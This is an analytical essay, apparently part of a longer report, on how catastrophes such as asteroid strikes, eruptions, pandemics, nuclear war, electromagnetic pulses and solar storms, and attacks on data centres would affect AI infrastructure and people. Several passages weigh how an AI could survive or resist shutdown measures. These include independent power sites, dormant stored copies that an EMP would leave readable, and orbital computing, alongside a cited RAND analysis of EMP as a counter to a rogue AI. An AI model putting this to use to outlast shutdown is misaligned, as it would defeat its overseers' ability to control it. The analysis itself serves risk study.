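An asteroid strike releases far more energy than any war, but nobody aims it. A stony object 1 kilometre across, with a density of 3 tonnes per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second, has a kinetic energy of

½ × (1.6 × 10¹² kg) × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ joules,

or about 75,000 megatons of TNT. The warheads in the 150 Tg war add up to 440 megatons. An object 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the volume and, at the same speed, a thousand times the energy.

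As a rule of thumb, the distance at which an explosion flattens most houses rises only with the cube root of its energy. If that distance is 5 kilometres for a one-megaton explosion at ground level, it's about 210 kilometres for the smaller asteroid, whose blast would flatten most houses across 0.03% of the Earth's surface. By the same rule, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons would flatten an area about half as large. But the warheads would fall on cities, while the asteroid would most likely land in an ocean or somewhere thinly populated. The asteroid's blast would therefore miss nearly every data centre, though a strike at sea could flood those on the coast. For the larger asteroid, the rule gives a distance of 2,100 kilometres, or nearly 3% of the Earth's surface, but it isn't reliable for explosions that large.

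| | 1 km asteroid | 10 km asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between impacts | roughly half a million years | roughly 100 million years or more |
| Energy | about 75,000 megatons | about 75 million megatons |
| Severe blast | a few hundred kilometres around | a large part of a continent |
| Dust and darkness | dim and cold for years if it hits land | too dark for plants to grow for months, perhaps up to two years |

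*Influencias astronómicas sobre la evolución geológica y biológica de la tierra* (2025), a Spanish-language study of how events in space have shaped life on Earth, describes how a large impact or a massive eruption can surround the planet with fine dust, which, like the soot from a nuclear war, would do harm far beyond the blast. The dust could cause at least a small ice age. The study's models of the cooling balance incoming and outgoing radiation but ignore the heat carried by moving air, so they explain the mechanism better than they predict temperatures. Varne and colleagues regard the 150 Tg war as a stand-in for the worst loss of sunlight from any cause, which seems reasonable for a 1-kilometre asteroid but too mild for a 10-kilometre one.

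An object about 10 kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago, and roughly three-quarters of all species died out. After a similar impact today, solar panels would produce almost no power for months, debris falling back through the air might start fires across whole continents, and very few people would be left to run other power stations. Some small animals survived the first impact, and a disk in a deep, dry vault might survive a similar one. Astronomers have found well over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth this century.

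Very large volcanic eruptions happen more often, perhaps once every few tens of thousands of years. The eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago would have destroyed everything for tens of kilometres around. Ash can fall across an area as large as a subcontinent, where it clogs the air filters of generators and cooling plant and, when wet, short-circuits power lines. The worldwide effect comes from sulphur, which forms a haze of tiny droplets in the stratosphere. The droplets mainly scatter sunlight instead of absorbing it, so they don't heat the air and rise as soot does. According to the National Academies, volcanic particles stay in the stratosphere for one to several years. Ordinary solar panels can use scattered light, but power plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors cannot. Even the much smaller eruption of Tambora in 1815 led to failed harvests and famine, so people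 would again be harmed more than well-protected machines.

### Losing the operators

A severe pandemic would leave machines intact but remove the people who maintain them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population. COVID-19 is the best-documented modern case, but it is a weak test because it killed only around 1% of the people it infected, or fewer. Electricity supplies mostly held, though New York's grid operator housed control-room staff on site in spring 2020 because it had few trained replacements.

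Skilled work doesn't decline in proportion to the number of workers. Suppose a control room needs six trained operators at a time and employs 30. If 40% are sick, the remaining 18 can just cover three shifts a day. If 70% are sick, nine remain and the room can't run around the clock. Sick workers may come back, but if they die, new ones have to be trained, and the people who could train them may be dead too.

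A power station also relies on other workplaces. If it needs five services, such as fuel deliveries and telephone links, and each has an independent 90% chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is 59%. Automation would delay the collapse in some places. Gwern expects nuclear and hydroelectric plants to run unattended for weeks or months, but a safety rule or an automatic protection system might shut a reactor down well before its fuel ran out. Any power line that a storm brought down after that would stay down because no one would be there to repair it.

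The outcome depends on how many people die. If half of all operators survived, governments could send the survivors to the most important plants and let the rest shut down. Data centres might receive some of the remaining power, especially if people thought AI could help find a treatment. If nearly everyone died, the grid would probably fail region by region, and today's AI would stop everywhere except at sites with their own power supply.

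A solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear war could also cause a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. The National Academies warn that a breakdown in energy could disable water, food, health care and communications in ways that are hard to predict. Recovery can also stall because each repair may depend on another. Restarting a dead grid takes power stations that can start without outside electricity, working communications to coordinate them, and crews with fuel for their trucks. But refineries and fuel pumps need electricity, and telephone networks have only enough battery power for hours or days.

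People would suffer terribly from such a breakdown. Modern farms need diesel and artificial fertiliser, and cities need lorries to bring them food. But about a billion people lived without an electricity supply in 1800, and some communities could return to farming by hand, a fallback that AI does not have.

### People and machines compared

Each catastrophe damages several of the layers an AI depends on. In this comparison, S marks an entry based on a study and I marks an inference.

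| Catastrophe | People who run the machines | Electricity | Data centres and chips | Stored copies | Industry that makes parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nuclear war | Up to 2.5 billion without food (S) | Wrecked in the war zone, strained elsewhere (I) | Mostly intact outside the war zone (I) | Nearly all survive (I) | Trade disrupted worldwide (S) |
| Large nuclear war | More than 5 billion without food (S) | Solar and wind output down 59% (S); grids wrecked in target countries (I) | Heavy losses in target countries (I) | Many survive (I) | Most advanced production stops (I) |
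| 1 km asteroid | Famine, possibly as bad as after a large war (I) | Solar output low for years (I) | Few direct hits (I) | Nearly all survive (I) | Slows or stops as workers starve (I) |
| 10 km asteroid | Most die, perhaps all (I) | Fails almost everywhere (I) | Widespread fire and blast damage (I) | A few may survive in deep storage (I) | Ends (I) |
| Very large eruption | Widespread famine (I) | Ash damages regional grids (I) | Ash damages cooling nearby (I) | Nearly all survive (I) | Disrupted for years (I) |
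| Severe pandemic | Many or most die (I) | Fails as skilled staff run short (I) | Intact at first (I) | Intact (I) | Stops for lack of workers (I) |
| Loss of electricity and industry | Famine begins within months (I) | Gone (by definition) | Idle but largely intact (I) | Intact (I) | Gone (by definition) |

Most of these catastrophes would harm people more than hardware. Famine and disease kill people but leave servers intact, although today's servers would soon stop without people to maintain them. A worldwide power failure is the clearest exception, because it would stop the machines first. A nuclear war would kill people and destroy machines in the bombed cities, but distant countries may lose their harvests while their data centres survive.

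The famine after a large war would also be severe in the countries with the most computing power. In the 150 Tg case, the food available in the second year falls by about 99% in the United States and China and by about 65% in India. Australia and New Zealand do best. The scenario places warheads on the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, but not on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan's factories might escape the bombs but still stop for lack of imported materials. A real war could also easily be fought over Taiwan itself.

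However, comparing the share of people and of AI hardware lost can mislead. If a catastrophe killed 90% of humanity, some 800 million people would remain, many more than a species needs to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that anyone predicting human extinction has to explain why people in scattered places and different circumstances would all fail to adapt. Destroying 90% of all accelerators would also leave a great many, but accelerators everywhere need steady electricity, as well as replacements from the same few factories. People could therefore lose a larger share of their number than AI loses of its hardware and still be more likely to survive, at least while AI depends on them.

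A self-sufficient AI would survive a famine or a plague, but a dark sky would reduce its solar power, and a large enough asteroid impact would wreck its factories.

### Shared causes

Data centres that are far apart can still fail together if they share a grid, a supplier or a pool of technicians. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can greatly affect an AI's chance of survival. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions, whose failures may stop being isolated if many of them rely on the same infrastructure or AI models.

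Suppose an AI has 20 sites, and a catastrophe has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a shared cause that destroys every site. If it doesn't occur, each site still faces an independent 80% chance of destruction. Any one site is in exactly as much danger as before, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. But the chance of losing all 20 is now

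0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.51.

On average, two sites survive in both versions, but in the second, none survive half the time and about four survive the other half.

More generally, if c is the chance of the shared cause, q is each site's chance of destruction when it doesn't occur, and n is the number of sites, the chance of total loss is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

Adding sites lowers the chance of losing them all to independent failures, but not the chance of losing them all to a shared cause. With 200 independent sites at 90% risk each, the chance of losing every one is less than one in a billion, but with the shared cause it is still 50%. An AI, or the company that owns it, would gain more from one site with a separate power supply and its own spare parts than from a hundred more on the same grid.

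The models of war and famine do not include data centres, so they give no value for c. The value would also depend on the catastrophe and on whether copies of the AI are running or stored. A pandemic or a long blackout could have a c close to 1 for running copies but close to 0 for stored ones, which need no power. For a 10-kilometre asteroid, c might be close to 1 for both, and some people expect the same of an EMP.

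## Nuclear and laboratory tests on electronics

An electromagnetic pulse would be the quickest way for a catastrophe to reach thousands of computers. One nuclear explosion high above the ground can expose most of a continent to the pulse, which does not directly harm people. Experiments can partly show whether it would destroy the computers. The United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear weapons at high altitude until 1962, and engineers have since fired artificial pulses at relays, controllers and office computers. The published results cover older and simpler equipment than an AI data centre, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an AI would survive.

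### How the explosion makes a pulse

*The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a report for a US government laboratory, explains how a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon gives off only about 0.1% of its energy as gamma rays, but these produce the part of the pulse that threatens electronics. If the weapon explodes above about 30 kilometres, the gamma rays travel down until the air is dense enough to stop them, mostly between 40 and 20 kilometres up, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction, so together they emit a radio wave, like the current in a huge transmitting antenna. The wave and the gamma rays both travel at the speed of light, so each layer of air adds to the wave as it passes.

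The same process also limits the pulse, because the electrons knock others loose and make the air conductive, which partly short-circuits the field. A bigger bomb therefore doesn't make a proportionally stronger pulse. Nuclear weapons range from a few kilotons to tens of megatons, but Savage and colleagues estimate that their peak fields differ by only about a factor of ten, and a small weapon can produce a stronger field than a large one. Engineers use 50,000 volts per metre as the benchmark for the peak field at the worst-affected spot on the ground.

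Most places would receive much less. The pulse reaches everything within sight of the explosion. For an explosion at a height of 75 kilometres, that is a circle with a radius of about 970 kilometres. In one worked example, the average peak across that circle was 12% of the maximum, or about 6,200 volts per metre. A higher explosion exposes more ground to a weaker field. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, estimates that one explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three-quarters of the maximum. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions.

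The pulse also carries little energy. For a 500-kiloton weapon, the energy reaching the whole circle totals about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, less than two months' electricity for an American home. The pulse does harm because it arrives within tens of nanoseconds, and because a spark it causes inside a machine can open a path through which the machine's own power supply burns out its circuits.

This fast pulse is called E1, and two slower pulses follow it. The peak fields below come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019). Horton led the pulse research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works for the power industry.

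| Part | When it acts | Peak field on the ground | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Within about a microsecond | 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, mostly through attached cables; insulators on power lines |
| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 volts per metre | Similar to nearby lightning, against which much equipment already has protection |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Long power lines and the transformers they connect |

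E3 has a different cause. The explosion's hot, electrically charged debris pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and the field then springs back. Heated air in the upper atmosphere also rises across the field. These slow movements drive slowly varying direct currents through transmission lines (Lee and Overbye, 2018, *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid*).

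A field of 35 volts per kilometre, the value EPRI used, is more than a million times weaker than the E1 benchmark, but it acts along the entire line. Over 200 kilometres it adds up to 7,000 volts. If the line, its transformers and their connections to the ground had a combined resistance of 7 ohms, about 1,000 amperes would flow. Transformers are designed for alternating current. A steady current magnetises their iron cores in one direction until they saturate, which makes the transformers heat up and draw extra power from the grid. If this happens to many transformers at once, the grid's voltage can collapse. A collapse causes a blackout but leaves most equipment usable, whereas a burnt-out transformer can take a year or more to replace.

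### The explosions of 1962

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, some street lights failed, and a microwave telephone link stopped working. The electromagnetic pulse also damaged a radio transmitter used in a scientific experiment. Engineers later calculated that the pulse had driven about 140 amperes through the affected strings of street lights, which normally carried 6.6 amperes and probably failed at around 14.

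Starfish Prime showed that a pulse could break equipment far beyond the reach of any blast. It gave poor measurements of the pulse because physicists had badly underestimated its strength. Hans Bethe's 1957 analysis had left out the bending of the electrons' paths, and in the 1962 tests the signal exceeded the range of some recording instruments. Hawaii lay near the edge of the exposed area, where the field was weak, and its equipment used mostly vacuum tubes and bulky mechanical relays.

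The explosion also harmed satellites by creating an artificial radiation belt of electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Within months, about a third of the satellites then in low orbit had failed, including Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the test.

The Soviet Union carried out tests over Kazakhstan later that year. These are more relevant to a modern country because they took place over land, with long power and telephone lines below. The Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev reported the failures in 1994. An overhead communication line failed, as did a buried one more than 600 kilometres from the point beneath the explosion. Insulators broke down on power lines, and some lines fell off their poles. Diesel generators, the usual backup at data centres, failed too. Savage and colleagues think the slower parts of the pulse contributed to the communication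 failures, but attribute the other failures to E1.

The lists of damage from the American and Soviet tests omit how many similar devices survived, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Today's electronics are far more delicate than the equipment of 1962. They are also more numerous, so a pulse could disable many of them even if the failure rate were low.

### Pulses in the laboratory

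Testing a complete modern installation with an artificial pulse from above is rarely practical, because it takes an enormously powerful source to cover a system with hundreds of metres of cable. Instead, engineers usually calculate how much voltage the cables would pick up, then inject pulses of known voltage into the sockets where the cables enter a device.

Metatech, where Savage and colleagues worked, ran these tests for a commission that the US Congress had set up to study EMP. The engineers kept each device running, sent a pulse lasting about 50 nanoseconds into one socket, checked for faults, and raised the voltage step by step. They distinguished upsets, which a restart usually fixed, from permanent damage.

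| Device | Results with fast pulses |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical relays | No failure up to 8,000 volts |
| Digital relay with good surge protection | Upset at 3,200 volts; no damage |
| Industrial controller in a plastic case | Damage from about 1,000 volts at its weakest socket |
| Network switch | Upset at 2,000 to 2,500 volts |
| Office computer | Network connections upset at 4,500 to 5,000 volts; serial port destroyed at 750 volts; mains connection unharmed |

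The engineers then compared these thresholds with the voltages that cables would pick up. A 100-metre control cable lying on the ground would typically pick up between 380 and 780 volts, depending on the height of the explosion. A vertical cable only 4 metres long would pick up 1,200 to 4,000 volts, because the ground suppresses the field around it less. About one ground-level cable in a hundred would carry 10,000 volts. On these figures, one controller could fail while a better-protected model beside it kept working.

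The method could underestimate or overestimate the damage from a real pulse. A real pulse would strike every socket at once, and the combined effect could be worse than any single injection. Damage can also go unnoticed, as with one controller that gave increasingly inaccurate readings before it broke. But an injected pulse bypasses the building, and a real one might lose most of its strength before reaching the socket. Two devices that do the same job can also respond very differently to a pulse, so a result for an office computer is weak evidence about a server with eight accelerators.

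### The grid experiments of 2019

EPRI (2019), the fullest study of a power grid, took three years and involved 63 American utilities. It combined laboratory tests with scenarios from Los Alamos. For E1, the researchers used a hypothetical one-megaton explosion at a height of 200 kilometres, with a peak field of 25,000 volts per metre, and repeated the analysis at 50,000. They exposed grid equipment directly to a strong field and, in separate tests, injected surges through its cables. They also measured how much of a radio signal the walls of real substation control buildings blocked.

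Equipment withstood the direct field better than the researchers had expected. Surges through cables were the greater problem, because the equipment failed at lower voltages than expected and the cables picked up higher ones. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately strong pulse could disrupt or damage about 5% of the digital protective relays on the transmission lines of a whole interconnection, a large region of synchronized power stations, and that a severe pulse could affect about 15%. These relays detect faults and disconnect lines before the faults spread.

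If a line needs a working relay at each end and the failures are independent, a loss of 15% of relays would leave about 28% of lines (1 − 0.85²) with at least one affected relay, and a loss of 5% would leave about 10%. Some lines have duplicate relays, which would help unless both were of the same vulnerable type. EPRI thought E1 was unlikely to cause an immediate blackout across a whole interconnection, but did not know how the damaged relays would affect the grid's stability.

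For E3, EPRI simulated explosions over 11 locations. It found that some explosions could cause a voltage collapse over an area the size of several states or larger, but none brought down the whole national grid. Widespread damage to large transformers also looked unlikely. Horton concluded that the results did not support fears of a nationwide blackout lasting for years.

The study behind this conclusion left out power stations, local distribution lines, and the homes and businesses that use the power, as well as gas, water and telecommunications. Horton warned that a pulse would "hit everything". He expected recovery to be similar to recovery from earlier blackouts, provided utilities had first protected their equipment against E1.

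The study also drew strong criticism from people who consider the danger greater. In the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), a group convened by the US Air Force's university warned that policymakers who relied on the study would fail to adopt effective protection. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018) gave a much bleaker forecast than the study in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, which came out of the group's first conference. They claim that most experts expect a grid disabled by a pulse or solar storm to stay down for weeks to months.

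Both EPRI and the task force have a stake in the answer. According to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, its members represent about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States, and those companies would have to pay for much of the protection. The task force was set up to draw attention to electromagnetic threats, and its estimate came from a conference rather than an experiment. EPRI has better evidence for the parts of the grid it studied, but the power could still plausibly be out for weeks if many controllers fail in the power stations and local networks that EPRI left out.

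Nuclear plants might not be the refuge that Gwern expected either. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that remove this heat need electricity. Stuckenberg and colleagues write that some plants would have only about 16 hours of battery power for cooling. That is a worst case because plants also have emergency generators, but those generators need fuel and working controls. An AI that depends on a nearby reactor would therefore need the reactor's support systems to survive too.

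### Inside a data centre

A conductor one centimetre long in a field of 50,000 volts per metre would pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy a small electronic component if the conductor led straight to it. But Vermeer cites government guidance that a metal-clad building with no windows weakens the field tenfold, so the same conductor inside would pick up only about 50 volts. In the average field of the earlier example, it would pick up about 6 volts. Masonry and concrete weaken the field less, but metal racks and server cases may add some protection.

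The building protects its contents only if the pulse doesn't get in another way. Long metal cables can carry a surge through the wall, and doors, vents and badly sealed joints let in part of the field. Most data travels between buildings on optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity, but power cables can bring in a surge. Surge protectors and backup power systems might stop much of it. Other possible weak points are the short copper cables between servers and the sensors and controllers of the cooling plant, much of which is outdoors. Savage and colleagues report that tests on telephone switching centres found between 1,000 and 10,000 volts on indoor cables. Voltages in that range have ruined some computer ports and left others working.

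More calculation alone would not remove the uncertainty about how much an electromagnetic pulse would damage a data centre. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effects without setting one off. The results of a test on one site might not apply to another with different walls, cables and surge protectors.

Staff could do much to restore a data centre after the pulse. Most upsets in the Metatech tests cleared when somebody switched the device off and on again, though in some cases the engineers had to reload its program. Data centre staff could do the same and move work away from broken servers. If 10% of the servers in a building failed, the other 90% could still run many copies of a model, as long as the cooling and network survived. Without staff, a fault that a technician could clear in minutes might shut the site down permanently.

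Damage to the power supply is easier to predict because the grid is outdoors. Its lines are long enough to collect both E1 and E3, and its substations usually have no staff on site. Savage and colleagues calculated that one explosion 170 kilometres above Ohio would expose 1,765 of the highest-voltage substations in the United States, about 83% of them. They also estimated that E1 could put 200,000 to 400,000 volts on local distribution lines, whose insulators typically begin to fail at about 100,000 volts in a lightning strike. Insulators can withstand higher voltages when the pulse is very short, so it is unclear how many would fail, but each line has so many that even a small failure rate could cut the supply.

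A data centre whose computers survived the pulse could still lose power, because the pulse would have disrupted the industry that supplies fuel for its generators. Vermeer also considers damage to the grid more plausible than damage to the computers.

Stored copies would be much safer. The magnetic field of a 50,000 volt-per-metre pulse is about 0.17 millitesla (the electric field divided by the speed of light), which is roughly three times the Earth's own field and thousands of times too weak to erase a hard disk. Unplugged disks and spare accelerators still in their packaging also have no long cables to collect a surge and no power supply to feed one. An EMP could therefore stop many running copies at once and leave nearly every dormant copy readable.

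### Solar storms

The Sun also produces something like E3. In a coronal mass ejection, it throws out billions of tonnes of charged particles, which can reach the Earth one to three days later (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2019, *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0 2019 Report*). The particles disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long lines. A solar storm produces no E1, so it would not send a fast surge into servers. It would threaten AI on the ground almost entirely through the power supply.

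The most famous geomagnetic storm came in 1859, before there were power grids. It gave telegraph operators electric shocks and drove enough current through some lines that operators could send messages with their batteries disconnected. In March 1989, a weaker storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power, most for around nine hours. It also damaged a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. The May 2024 storm, the strongest in about two decades, disrupted satellite navigation. New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution, but no major grid collapsed.

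Geomagnetic storms are an imperfect guide to the effects of a nuclear pulse, as EPRI has stressed to the US Senate. Power companies in North America plan for a once-in-a-century storm with a peak field of about 8 volts per kilometre, adjusted for location and soil. EPRI's nuclear scenario reached 35 volts per kilometre. However, E3, the slow part of the pulse, lasts minutes, while a storm can last days. Because transformers take time to overheat, a brief, strong field may do less damage than a weaker, longer one. A storm can also affect several continents at once, while each nuclear explosion affects only the region beneath it.

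Estimates of transformer damage vary widely. In 2010, Metatech calculated that an extreme storm could put more than 300 of the largest American transformers at risk of permanent damage. A summary of the work, which involved FERC, the US energy regulator, and other agencies, warned of long outages and "unacceptable societal burdens". In 2012, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, concluded that voltage collapse was the most likely result and that damage would mostly affect older or unusually vulnerable transformers. The 1989 storm fits NERC's conclusion better, since Quebec had most of its power back within a day. The mild effects of the 2024 storm are weaker evidence because it was much smaller than the one in 1859.

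The warning time would also let an AI's operators save their work, fill their fuel tanks and shut machines down in an orderly way before the grid failed.

### Computing in orbit

If the danger to an AI on the ground comes mainly from failing power and supply networks, an AI might escape it by running on satellites. A satellite doesn't need the grid, and soot in the stratosphere would not dim the sunlight on its panels. *Project Suncatcher*, Google's plan for data centres in space, would put groups of satellites in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night, where sunlight is almost constant. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes one proposed group of 81 satellites flying within a radius of one kilometre, linked by lasers and meant to work for five years.

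*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a radiation test of one of Google's TPUs. The company's researchers put the chip in a proton beam at a laboratory in California while it ran in an ordinary server system. The beam covered the whole package, including the memory stacked beside the processor. They measured the dose in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and looked for crashes and wrong results as the dose accumulated.

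The system crashed on average once for every 5,000 rads per chip. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives Google's expected dose in orbit as about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over five years, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. If crashes occurred at the same rate per rad in orbit, one chip would crash about once in 33 years, but 1,000 chips together would have a crash about every 12 days. Google's researchers considered the five-year dose acceptable, and a restart would usually fix a crash.

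They also found wrong results that the memory's error checks had not flagged. Such silent errors are more troublesome for an AI on its own. One wrong calculation might spoil a single answer, but a corrupted weight could affect every answer until the satellite loaded a clean copy. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends error-correcting memory, regular scans of stored data, and repeating important calculations. It also describes the reliability of ordinary commercial chips in space as uncertain. Radiation-resistant chips are available, but they are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

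Actual launches have been small compared with these plans. *Space-CIM* (2026) lists as a milestone the first use of an Nvidia H100 accelerator in space, where it trained a small language model. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched it in November 2025 on a satellite about the size of a small refrigerator. A Chinese company, ADA Space, launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold a model such as Mistral's Large 4, so satellites of this kind could not serve as a backup site for a leading AI.

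An AI running on satellites would also be exposed to X-rays, which carry about 70% of a high-altitude nuclear explosion's energy. The atmosphere absorbs them before they reach the ground, but it doesn't shield satellites within sight of the explosion. Satellites out of sight would later pass through the artificial radiation belt that the explosion creates. In *High Altitude Nuclear Detonations Against Low Earth Orbit Satellites* (2001), the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that a single small weapon could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks to months.

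Google's proton test doesn't show how its chips would fare in such a belt, which would consist mainly of electrons. Thick aluminium stops many electrons, so well-shielded chips might do better than the agency estimated. If the belt still raised the dose behind the shielding to 3,000 rads a year, 20 times the expected level, the satellites would receive their planned five-year dose in three months. Solar panels would be harder to protect because any shield in front of them must let in light, and damage to the panels contributed to several of the satellite failures in 1962. A nuclear war that included high-altitude explosions could therefore disable orbital data centres far from any target.

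Other catastrophes would leave the satellites working at first but end the launches that replace them. During a pandemic or a famine, an orbital AI might keep running after data centres on the ground had shut down. Without working ground stations, it would be contained. Nobody would bring it new chips, and satellites in a tight formation would need propellant to avoid drifting apart or colliding. Solar storms would heat the upper atmosphere, which would increase drag on the satellites and shorten their time in orbit. A satellite that lasted five years, as designed, would stop working years before the sky cleared after a nuclear war that produced 150 Tg of soot.

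## Records of data centres under attack, in blackouts and in daily wear

In 2026, drones and missiles hit working data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. In 2025, a fire burned part of South Korea's main government data centre, and a blackout cut power to nearly all of Spain and Portugal. The owners' later reports make it possible to work out which services survived the loss of their data centre, which data was lost permanently, and how much labour the recovery took. Maintenance records from large fleets of computers show how quickly the equipment wears out in normal use.

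### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another strike landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, for the claim that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. AWS confirmed the strikes, which damaged the buildings and cut the power. The water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. At one site in the Emirates, emergency crews reportedly shut off both the mains power and the backup generators to contain a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

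AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. But the zones in the Emirates and Bahrain were all within range of the same drones. In the Emirates, the drones knocked out two of the three zones. The third kept working, though *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reported indirect effects on some of its services. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

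AWS began urging customers in Bahrain to leave after the first zone failed, and most had done so before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They copied whatever data they could still reach or restored backups in other regions. The few weeks between the two failures probably saved a lot of data.

In September, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

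### Yandex and Datagroup

Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, lost a larger share of its computing. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of its five data centres. One was a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga that Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as the country's biggest. Two of the three stopped completely, according to CNews' *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026). Email, maps, taxis, food delivery and some banking failed across Russia.

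Some Yandex services began to return on the day of the last strike, and by 30 October all of them had their main functions back. Russia's digital ministry found reserve sites for Yandex's most important systems, as *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026) reports. Engineers also moved equipment to new buildings, reassembled storage racks and set up a new cloud zone in 13 days, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

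Yandex's business customers permanently lost 2.84% of their cloud data after drone strikes. The company blamed critical damage to equipment and customers' lack of backups, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing.

Yandex Disk, the company's storage service for ordinary users, did better. In mid-November, users could reach 99.55% of their data, and by 2 December 99.99% of their files, with no confirmed permanent losses. *Данные не пропадут* (2026) credits a method called erasure coding. The software splits a file into fragments and calculates some extra ones, so that it can rebuild the file from any large enough set. For example, if a file has six data fragments and three extra ones, any six of the nine can rebuild it. If three sites hold three fragments each,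 the file survives the loss of any one site and takes up 1.5 times its original size, whereas a full second copy would double it. If two sites fail, the file is unreadable until someone recovers at least three more fragments from the damaged drives. Yandex's staff spent weeks moving and checking drives, which is presumably why the last files came back late.

The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir also held three supercomputers for training AI models. A few days after the strikes, Connor Martin expected the loss of these machines to set back Russian AI, because Russia can't easily replace their American-designed chips (the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Yandex later said that the machines were undamaged and that it had moved them (24 часа's *Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*). It intends to keep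 training language models on them (Sostav.ru's *«Яндекс» перевез три суперкомпьютера после атак на дата-центры*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in reporting good news and has not officially disclosed the extent of the damage. But its claim is plausible, because a drone can leave most of a data centre's servers untouched and still stop it by damaging the power distribution or the cooling (Mint's *Decoded*).

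A heavier weapon leaves less equipment to recover. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile hit a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup. The company said the missile had destroyed all the equipment and that it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).

### A fire in South Korea and a blackout in Iberia

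On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery accidentally caught fire while workers were moving backup batteries at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses computers for much of the government. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems. Officials had to shut down hundreds more, for a total of 709 by their later count. The fire disrupted postal banking, identity checks and emergency services' location tracking. Restoring the last systems took about three months, and the government moved some of them to another centre in Daegu.

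The permanent loss was G-Drive, an online storage system where about 125,000 civil servants kept their work. It held 858 terabytes, and the government had no other copy, reportedly because there was too much data to back up. The same space would hold about 800 copies of Mistral's Large 4 at one byte per parameter, so size would not stop any owner from backing up a model's weights.

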